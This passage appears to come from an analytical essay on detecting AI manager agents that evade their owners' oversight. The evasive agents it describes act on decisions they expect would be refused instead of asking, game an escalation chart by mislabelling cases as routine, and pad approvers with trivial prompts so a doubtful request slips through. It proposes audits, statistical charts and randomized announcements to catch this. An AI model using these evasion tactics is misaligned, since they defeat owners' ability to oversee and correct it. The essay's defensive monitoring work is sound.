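When a manager agent answers other agents' questions itself, the share of questions falls in the owners' inbox but not in the agents' internal messages. The manager could still be evading the owners by answering the questions they would say no to and forwarding the rest. Auditors can check this by asking the owners to review a random sample of the manager's answers.

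### Comparing unasked actions with questions

Owners learn the most from would-be refusals when they compare them with the questions they received. The table compares the two for three agents that each meet 100 novel cases, with the chance of refusal spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two are the faithful and evasive agents from the earlier examples. The third overlooks half the cases at random, acts on those, and asks about the rest.

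| Agent | Questions the owners refuse | Unasked actions they would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 50% | 12.5% |
| Overlooks cases at random | 50% | 50% |
| Evasive | 19% | 69% |

A faithful agent acts without asking when it expects the owners to approve, so they object to a smaller share of those actions than of the ones it asks about. With an evasive agent, they object to a larger share of the actions it takes without asking. If a new model just notices fewer novel cases, the two shares should be similar.

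Owners need a fair number of cases to see the difference. Suppose an audit finds ten novel cases in which an agent acted without asking. If the agent overlooks cases at random, there is a 17% chance that at least seven of those actions would have been refused. With 40 such cases, the chance of at least 28 is only about 1%. Even in history B, where the freight company's agents ask about only 15% of novel cases, a monthly sample of 300 decisions contains only about ten novel cases in which they didn't ask, so collecting enough takes several months.

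A change of model can greatly increase the number of missed questions even if the new model has no motive to hide them. In DelegationBench, Pochampally measured how often models acted in scenarios where most of the human labelers would have held back. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 20.2% of them and GPT-OSS-20B in 58.8%. A company that switched from the first to the second might find almost three times as many missed questions. The timing of the increase would suggest that the switch caused it, and running old cases through both models would confirm this.

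Dates and workloads also help separate the other causes. Overloaded agents should ask fewer questions in busy weeks, while evasive agents should delay requests that are likely to be refused more than requests from the same week that are likely to be approved.

### Why more approvals prove little

When owners approve a growing share of the questions they receive, the agents may have learned what the owners want and stopped proposing things they dislike. But the agents may also be withholding the questions most likely to get a no, which is the only reason the evasive agent above has an 81% approval rate.

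The approval rate also depends on what kind of question the agents ask. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. At those rates, an organization whose requests were split evenly between plans and individual actions would have an overall approval rate of 79%. If plans fell to a tenth of requests, the rate would rise to 93%, even though neither the agents nor the owners had changed their standards.

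Tired approvers can also raise the approval rate. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and answered permission prompts. Once per session, the researchers replaced a prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real owners, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing such prompts with its own classifier. But the decline within sessions is a good reason not to read a high approval rate as agreement.

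Owners can tell overload from evasion by having a rested colleague review some approved questions without seeing the original answers. If the colleague would have refused many of them, the approver is part of the problem.

Overload can also make faithful agents ask fewer questions. Suppose an error is normally four times as bad as a question, and a busy month makes each question 50% more burdensome. The faithful agent then asks 25 questions instead of 50, and the owners would have refused 19% of the actions it takes without asking, up from 12.5%. That is still well below the 50% of its questions that they would refuse if they read them carefully.

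### A chart that allows for the mix of cases

These comparisons take time, and owners who watch a monthly figure in the meantime will tend to react to random variation. The comparisons also have to allow for changes in the cases themselves. Hospitals have the same difficulty when they judge surgeons by their patients' death rates, which depend on how ill the patients were. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, designed a chart that takes each patient's risk into account.

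In data from a British heart surgery center, 2.5% of trainee surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.6% for the whole center. In 1995, a chart that wasn't adjusted for patients' risk signaled that the trainees were unusually good. The risk-adjusted chart didn't, because the trainees had easier cases. An organization can look more competent for the same reason when its work becomes more routine.

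Applied to questions, the chart works like this:

1. Someone other than the agents estimates p, the probability that a faithful organization would have asked about the case, from facts available before the agents decided.
2. The owners choose how large a change they want to detect. Steiner and colleagues express this as an odds ratio, R. With R at 0.5, the chart looks for a halving of the odds that the agents ask. If p is 60%, the odds of a question are 1.5 to 1, and halving them corresponds to a probability of 43%.
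3. If the agents didn't ask, the case scores −ln(1 − p + Rp). If they asked, it scores ln(R) − ln(1 − p + Rp).
4. The owners add each score to a running total, but set the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
5. When the total reaches a limit, h, they investigate and start again from zero.

Each score is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the agents' choice would be if the odds had halved, divided by how likely it is under the baseline. (Steiner and colleagues draw the chart for decreases downward from zero, but the calculation is the same.)

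| Expected probability of a question | Score if the agents didn't ask | Score if they asked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.05 | −0.64 |
| 60% | +0.36 | −0.34 |
| 90% | +0.60 | −0.10 |

Silence on a case that almost any faithful agent would raise therefore counts twelve times as much as silence on a case that few would. The score cannot fall below zero, so an organization cannot build up credit. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgeons with an expected death rate of 10% who then lost six patients in a row. Right after the sixth death, the chart with this floor was above its limit in every simulation, while an older chart without the floor was beyond its limit in only 32% of them.

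To estimate p, Steiner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the center's first two years of operations. It predicted death rates from 2.5% for the lowest-risk patients to 86% for the highest. Owners could fit a similar model to months in which an audit found few missed questions. The matched pairs in DelegationBench suggest some features to include. Pochampally found that the ten models chose to act 78 to 100 points less often when the user hadn't requested the action, 17 to 63 points less often when nobody could undo it, and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were higher. These figures describe how agents behave, and the models differ too much for the figures alone to establish how a faithful agent should behave.

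For example, if p is 60% for every novel case and the limit is 4, agents that ask about 60% of novel cases will trigger a false alarm roughly once in every 1,200. If they ask about only 15%, as in history B, the chart will reach its limit after about 17 novel cases.

The chart must sample questions and unasked decisions at the same rate. If the freight company's owners chart all 60 questions from a month of history B but only the ten or so unasked novel cases in their audit sample, the agents will seem to ask about roughly 85% of novel cases. The owners could instead chart a 3% sample of all 10,000 decisions. In history B, this sample would contain about 12 novel cases a month, and the alarm would take about six weeks. In history A, where novel cases have become rarer, it would contain only three a month, so false alarms would be more than 30 years apart. The owners could then lower the limit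 to 2, which would detect history B in about three weeks and give a false alarm in history A about every three years.

### When the baseline is wrong

Even the right type of baseline can be inaccurate if the owners estimate it from too few cases. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, repeatedly drew samples from the heart surgery data and set up a new chart from each. They aimed for one false alarm per 1,000 patients. With about 50 deaths in the sample, the actual false alarm rate ranged from one per 564 to one per 1,420. Most of the error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate. Quadrupling the sample roughly halved the spread.

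Owners can allow for this uncertainty by drawing many random samples from their own past cases, calculating the limit each one implies, and choosing a limit that keeps false alarms rare enough in 95% of them. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) tested a similar correction in a simulation with survival times. Charts designed for a false alarm probability of 10% stayed at or below it about 90% of the time with the correction, compared with about 60% without it.

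A larger sample doesn't help if the baseline is wrong for the organization. If the owners give a manager agent authority over some matters and the faithful rate falls to 43%, a chart still set to 60% will raise an alarm after about 60 novel cases. A baseline that is too low is harder to notice. One fitted to history B would treat a 15% escalation rate as normal, and the chart would stay close to zero while the agents continued to withhold questions.

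Constantly refitting the baseline can have the same result, because each small decline becomes part of what the owners expect. Jones and Steiner advise updating a chart only with data from periods when the process was under control. For an AI-run organization, that means using only months that an independent audit has cleared.

Steiner and colleagues also warn that surgeons who help assess their patients' risk can overstate it, knowingly or not, and so always seem to do better than predicted. Agents could do the reverse and label awkward cases as routine. The expected probability of a question would then be low, so the chart would barely move when the agents asked none.

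### Combining the evidence

The owners can combine indicators using Bayes' rule. They start with the odds that many novel cases are not being escalated, then multiply those odds by how much more likely each finding is if that is true than if it isn't. The starting probability and the first pair of probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Finding | Probability if novel cases go unasked | Probability if they don't | Owners' belief afterwards |
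|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 10% |
| The overall escalation rate falls | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| The audit finds five or more unasked novel cases | 0.975 | 0.008 | 95% |

The falling rate multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because the rate usually falls in a healthy organization too. The audit result multiplies them by about 120. If the audit had found fewer than five cases, the owners' belief would have dropped to about 0.4%.

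The audit probabilities come from the earlier comparison of histories A and B, and they assume a reviewer who makes no errors. If the reviewer wrongly labels 2% of ordinary decisions as novel, the probability of 0.008 rises to 0.84, and the same finding raises the owners' belief only from 14% to about 17%. The evidence is also weaker if the organization falls between the two histories. The owners shouldn't multiply in a second figure from the same inbox, such as fewer questions per agent, as if it were a separate finding.

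The 95% is the probability that the agents aren't asking about novel cases. It doesn't show whether they overlooked these cases, misjudged what the owners wanted or avoided a refusal. Comparing what the agents did without asking with what they asked about can make an innocent oversight less plausible, but an agent that sincerely overestimates how often the owners would approve would produce much the same figures as an evasive one.

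The agents' written reasoning may help auditors tell competence from evasion. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing chatbot. The models' instructions included a regulation that required vendors to have an environmental certificate for large purchases, and certified vendors charged nearly twice as much as the others. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning. Auditors reading such records could often tell that an agent had seen the issue. But these models had been given the rule, and an agent facing a novel case would have no such rule to cite. An agent could also stop writing down its doubts if its principals penalized it for them.

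### Two interventions

Owners can learn more by changing the agents' situation and watching how they respond. They can make asking quicker, such as by keeping an owner on call and letting agents do other work while they wait. Or they can audit more decisions and tell the agents so. The table applies both changes to the faithful and evasive agents from the earlier examples, again over 100 novel cases.

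| Questions asked | Before | Asking costs half as much | Detection rises from 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful agent | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Evasive agent | 38 | 39 | 78 |

When asking takes less effort, the faithful agent checks more of its close calls. The evasive agent's behavior hardly changes, because it stays silent mainly to avoid losing the chance to act, which is worth 100 to it, while the effort of asking counts for only 2.

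More detection, by contrast, lowers the approval rate. Under the withholding inequality, doubling the chance of discovery would lead the evasive agent to ask questions with up to a 78% chance of refusal, rather than 38%. The owners would refuse an average of 58% of the 40 additional questions, so their approval rate would fall from 81% to 61%. A falling approval rate can therefore be a sign that an intervention is working.

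Real agents may respond less neatly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that telling a model how costly errors were improved one model's escalation decisions much more than another's. Their retrained version of Qwen3.5-9B followed all six cost ratios they tried, from 2 to 50. Owners should check that their model reacts to the cost of asking at all before they interpret a weak response.

Agents that don't respond to the audits may still be evading oversight. They may not believe the announcement, or they may expect a penalty only for actions the owners would have refused. With the original figures, an agent that expects this limited penalty never asks for approval, whether the detection rate is 20% or 40%.

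The wording of the announcement could matter as well. When Okamoto and colleagues presented the regulation as a firm requirement with no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. They then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly the price difference between the cheapest vendor and the cheapest certified one. Compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. The researchers varied audits and fines together and measured obedience to a rule, so the result may not apply to asking questions. It is still a reason to announce closer review without stating a penalty.

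### Why a faithful agent may ask more when watched

An increase in questions after the owners announce more audits doesn't necessarily mean the agent was evasive. A faithful agent could reasonably infer from the announcement that its owners care more about errors than it had thought. If it now treats an error as eight times as bad as a question, rather than four times, it asks 75 questions instead of 50.

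To tell a faithful agent from an evasive one, the owners can check what the agent used to do in cases like those it now asks about. A faithful agent used to take some of the actions it now asks about and not others, and the owners would refuse about 19% of the ones it took. An evasive agent used to take all of the actions it now asks about, and the owners would refuse 58% of them.

A model may also react to observation in ways that neither calculation predicts. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models internally to make them more or less aware of being tested. The size and direction of the resulting change in behavior depended on the model and the task. On some hypothetical harmful tasks, greater awareness made models more willing to comply. So owners can't assume that agents will be more careful when watched.

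Owners can separate the effect of auditing from the effect of merely having an audience by telling different agents different things. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), for example, some agents are told that researchers are monitoring and evaluating them, some that nobody is monitoring them, and some that researchers are the intended audience but are not monitoring them. The freight company could likewise announce audits in randomly chosen departments and tell the others only that the owners read their monthly reports.

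### Trivial questions and false alarms

Once agents know their principals are watching the escalation rate, they can raise it by asking about things that don't matter. In history B, 180 trivial questions on top of the 60 real ones would restore the rate to its original 2.4%, but the agents would still be asking about only 15% of novel cases.

The risk-adjusted chart is easy to game in this way if it includes every decision. A question about a case where p is close to zero scores −0.69, which cancels the score from silence on nearly two novel cases where p is 60%. The owners should therefore chart only cases that an independent reviewer considers novel. A question about an ordinary invoice then stays off the chart, so padding can't improve the result. The reviewer must not see whether the agents asked, because a question could make a case look novel.

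Trivial questions also use up attention that the owners need for doubtful requests. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so an agent that surrounds one doubtful request with dozens of harmless ones has a better chance of getting it approved. To detect such padding, the owners can mark each question as worth asking or not, and see whether the share worth asking falls after they start watching the escalation rate. They should avoid setting a target for the number of questions, since the easiest way to meet it is to ask pointless ones. But some pointless questions may come from honest agents that have become too cautious, and clearer instructions about what they may decide alone would help those agents more than a penalty.

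Every alarm also takes up the owners' time, which they set up an AI-run organization partly to save. An investigation is worthwhile if the probability of a problem is greater than the cost of investigating divided by the harm it would prevent. If the probability is 14%, the harm has to be more than seven times the cost. A falling rate can therefore justify a quick audit, but seldom a long inquiry into the agents' motives. Before starting a long inquiry, the owners should check the date of the last model change, the approval settings and the agents' internal messages, since an afternoon of checking may explain the fall. Steiner and colleagues similarly recommend that an independent expert examine the cases behind an alarm before anyone blames the surgeon, because the chart can't show the cause.

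Too many false alarms will teach the owners to ignore them. If the reviewer mislabels 2% of ordinary decisions, a healthy organization would set off the audit's alarm about ten times a year. If a second, independent reviewer checked every flagged case, there would be about one false alarm every seven years.
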